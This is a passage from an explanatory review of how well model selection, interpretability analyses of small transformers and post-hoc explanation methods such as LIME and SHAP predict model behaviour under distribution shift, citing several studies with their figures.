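Hsu and colleagues altered up to 6% of the cases in four datasets and widened the margin to allow for the change. More than 80% of the models remained in the set. This is evidence that a slightly different sample would have led to much the same list of candidates, but it does not show how those candidates would perform at another hospital.

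A simpler inequality in the same paper is more useful for choosing between models. If two classifiers disagree on 3% of the target cases, their accuracies on the target differ by at most 3 percentage points, because they are both right or both wrong on every other case. This holds even under concept shift, and the bound can be calculated without knowing the outcomes. A bank could run its point score and a boosted ensemble on this month's applications and count the disagreements. If there are few, it can choose the readable model knowing the most accuracy it could lose by doing so. Both models might still perform badly, however.

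Hsu and colleagues apply the inequality in the other direction to study deliberate attacks. Replacing a failed model with another near-optimal one can help only if the two models often disagree on the affected cases.

### Reading a network to forecast its behaviour

Studying the inside of a black-box model may also help predict its behavior. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge an interpretation by whether it predicts failures, and that its claims should be falsifiable and reproducible. The paper describes a feature that seemed to control a language model's refusals. Researchers had found it in chat-formatted text, and it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

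Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this kind of forecast directly. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules gave the same answers on the training data. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out source data. The researchers then tested them on strings such as ")(", where the counts match but the nesting is wrong.

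The 270 networks varied widely in how they classified the test strings. Of these, 66 accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 accepted a string if its first bracket was an opening one. That rule would have failed on the source data, so these networks must have used a different method there.

To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues looked at attention, the weights that set how much each position in the text contributes to a transformer's calculation. Using only source data, they searched for attention patterns that marked the places where more brackets had closed than opened. One-layer networks never had such a pattern and never learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with the pattern mostly followed the nesting rule on the test strings. Of the deeper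 networks that mostly followed the rule, 68% had the pattern.

Knowing how a network was trained could be just as informative. The table shows the AUC for predicting which unseen networks follow the nesting rule.

| Basis of the forecast | Networks with familiar training settings | Networks with new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Training settings alone (depth, width, weight penalty) | 0.95 | 0.54 |

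Examining the networks' internals helped most where past experience with similar networks gave no guidance. Li and colleagues found a comparable signal in 79 networks that turned English statements into questions. But in both tasks they knew the candidate rules beforehand, and they expect the analysis to be harder in large models and on realistic problems.

The attention pattern also predicted behaviour that it did not cause. When the researchers made the attention uniform, some networks followed the nesting rule less well, but those with the more common form of the pattern followed it better. In these networks, the pattern was suppressing the rule that it predicted. A pattern can therefore be useful for predicting how a network will behave but a poor guide to fixing it.

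Researchers often study a simplified version of a network instead of the network itself. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Dan Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the simplified version still behaves like the original after a shift. They trained small transformers to choose the right closing bracket among 20 types, with brackets nested up to ten deep. The original networks were almost perfect on unseen arrangements and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

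The researchers then took the 32-dimensional vectors that determine a network's attention and compressed them to as few as four dimensions. The compressed version gave nearly the same answers as the original on data like the training data, but it often failed on new arrangements of brackets that the original handled correctly. The compression kept coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer ones that the network needed for the new arrangements. Fine detail again mattered more after the shift, contrary to Hand's conjecture.

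A different simplification erred in the other direction. When Friedman and colleagues put all of the attention on the single highest-scoring position, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting, so a researcher who relied on it would have overestimated the original's performance.

Similar gaps appeared in larger networks trained to continue Java programs. Simplified stand-ins matched these networks less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, especially where the next word repeated an earlier one. When one part of a network was simplified, it matched the original on 75% of such predictions in Java, but on as few as 61% in the other languages. But there was no visible gap on more deeply nested Java code.

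Post-hoc explanations also only approximate the model, and they can hide the feature that will fail under shift. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives a simple example. Two features always agree in the source data, the first determines the outcome, and the black box uses only the second. An explanation that names the first feature matches the black box's predictions on every source case. If the features become independent and each is equally often positive and negative, the predictions match only 50% of the time. A reader who trusted the explanation would have expected perfect accuracy in the target data, but the black box does no better than guessing there.

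Lakkaraju and colleagues measured how often explanations of a five-layer network matched its predictions, first in the place that supplied the training data and then in another. They used bail decisions from two states, school records from two districts and health records from two counties.

| Explanation method | Bail: first state → second | School: first district → second | Health: first county → second |
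|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 79% → 64% | 68% → 57% | 81% → 69% |
| SHAP | 76% → 66% | 67% → 59% | 83% → 68% |
| MUSE | 75% → 59% | 66% → 51% | 79% → 61% |
| Their best robust method | 82% → 77% | 73% → 71% | 84% → 78% |

Their method fits explanations that must also match the network when an adversary slightly changes the inputs, and the match then drops much less under distribution shift. Even so, the explanation did not match the network's output for 23% of defendants in the second state. A readable model needs no separate explanation, so a reader can predict its exact output for any defendant, though not whether that output will be right.
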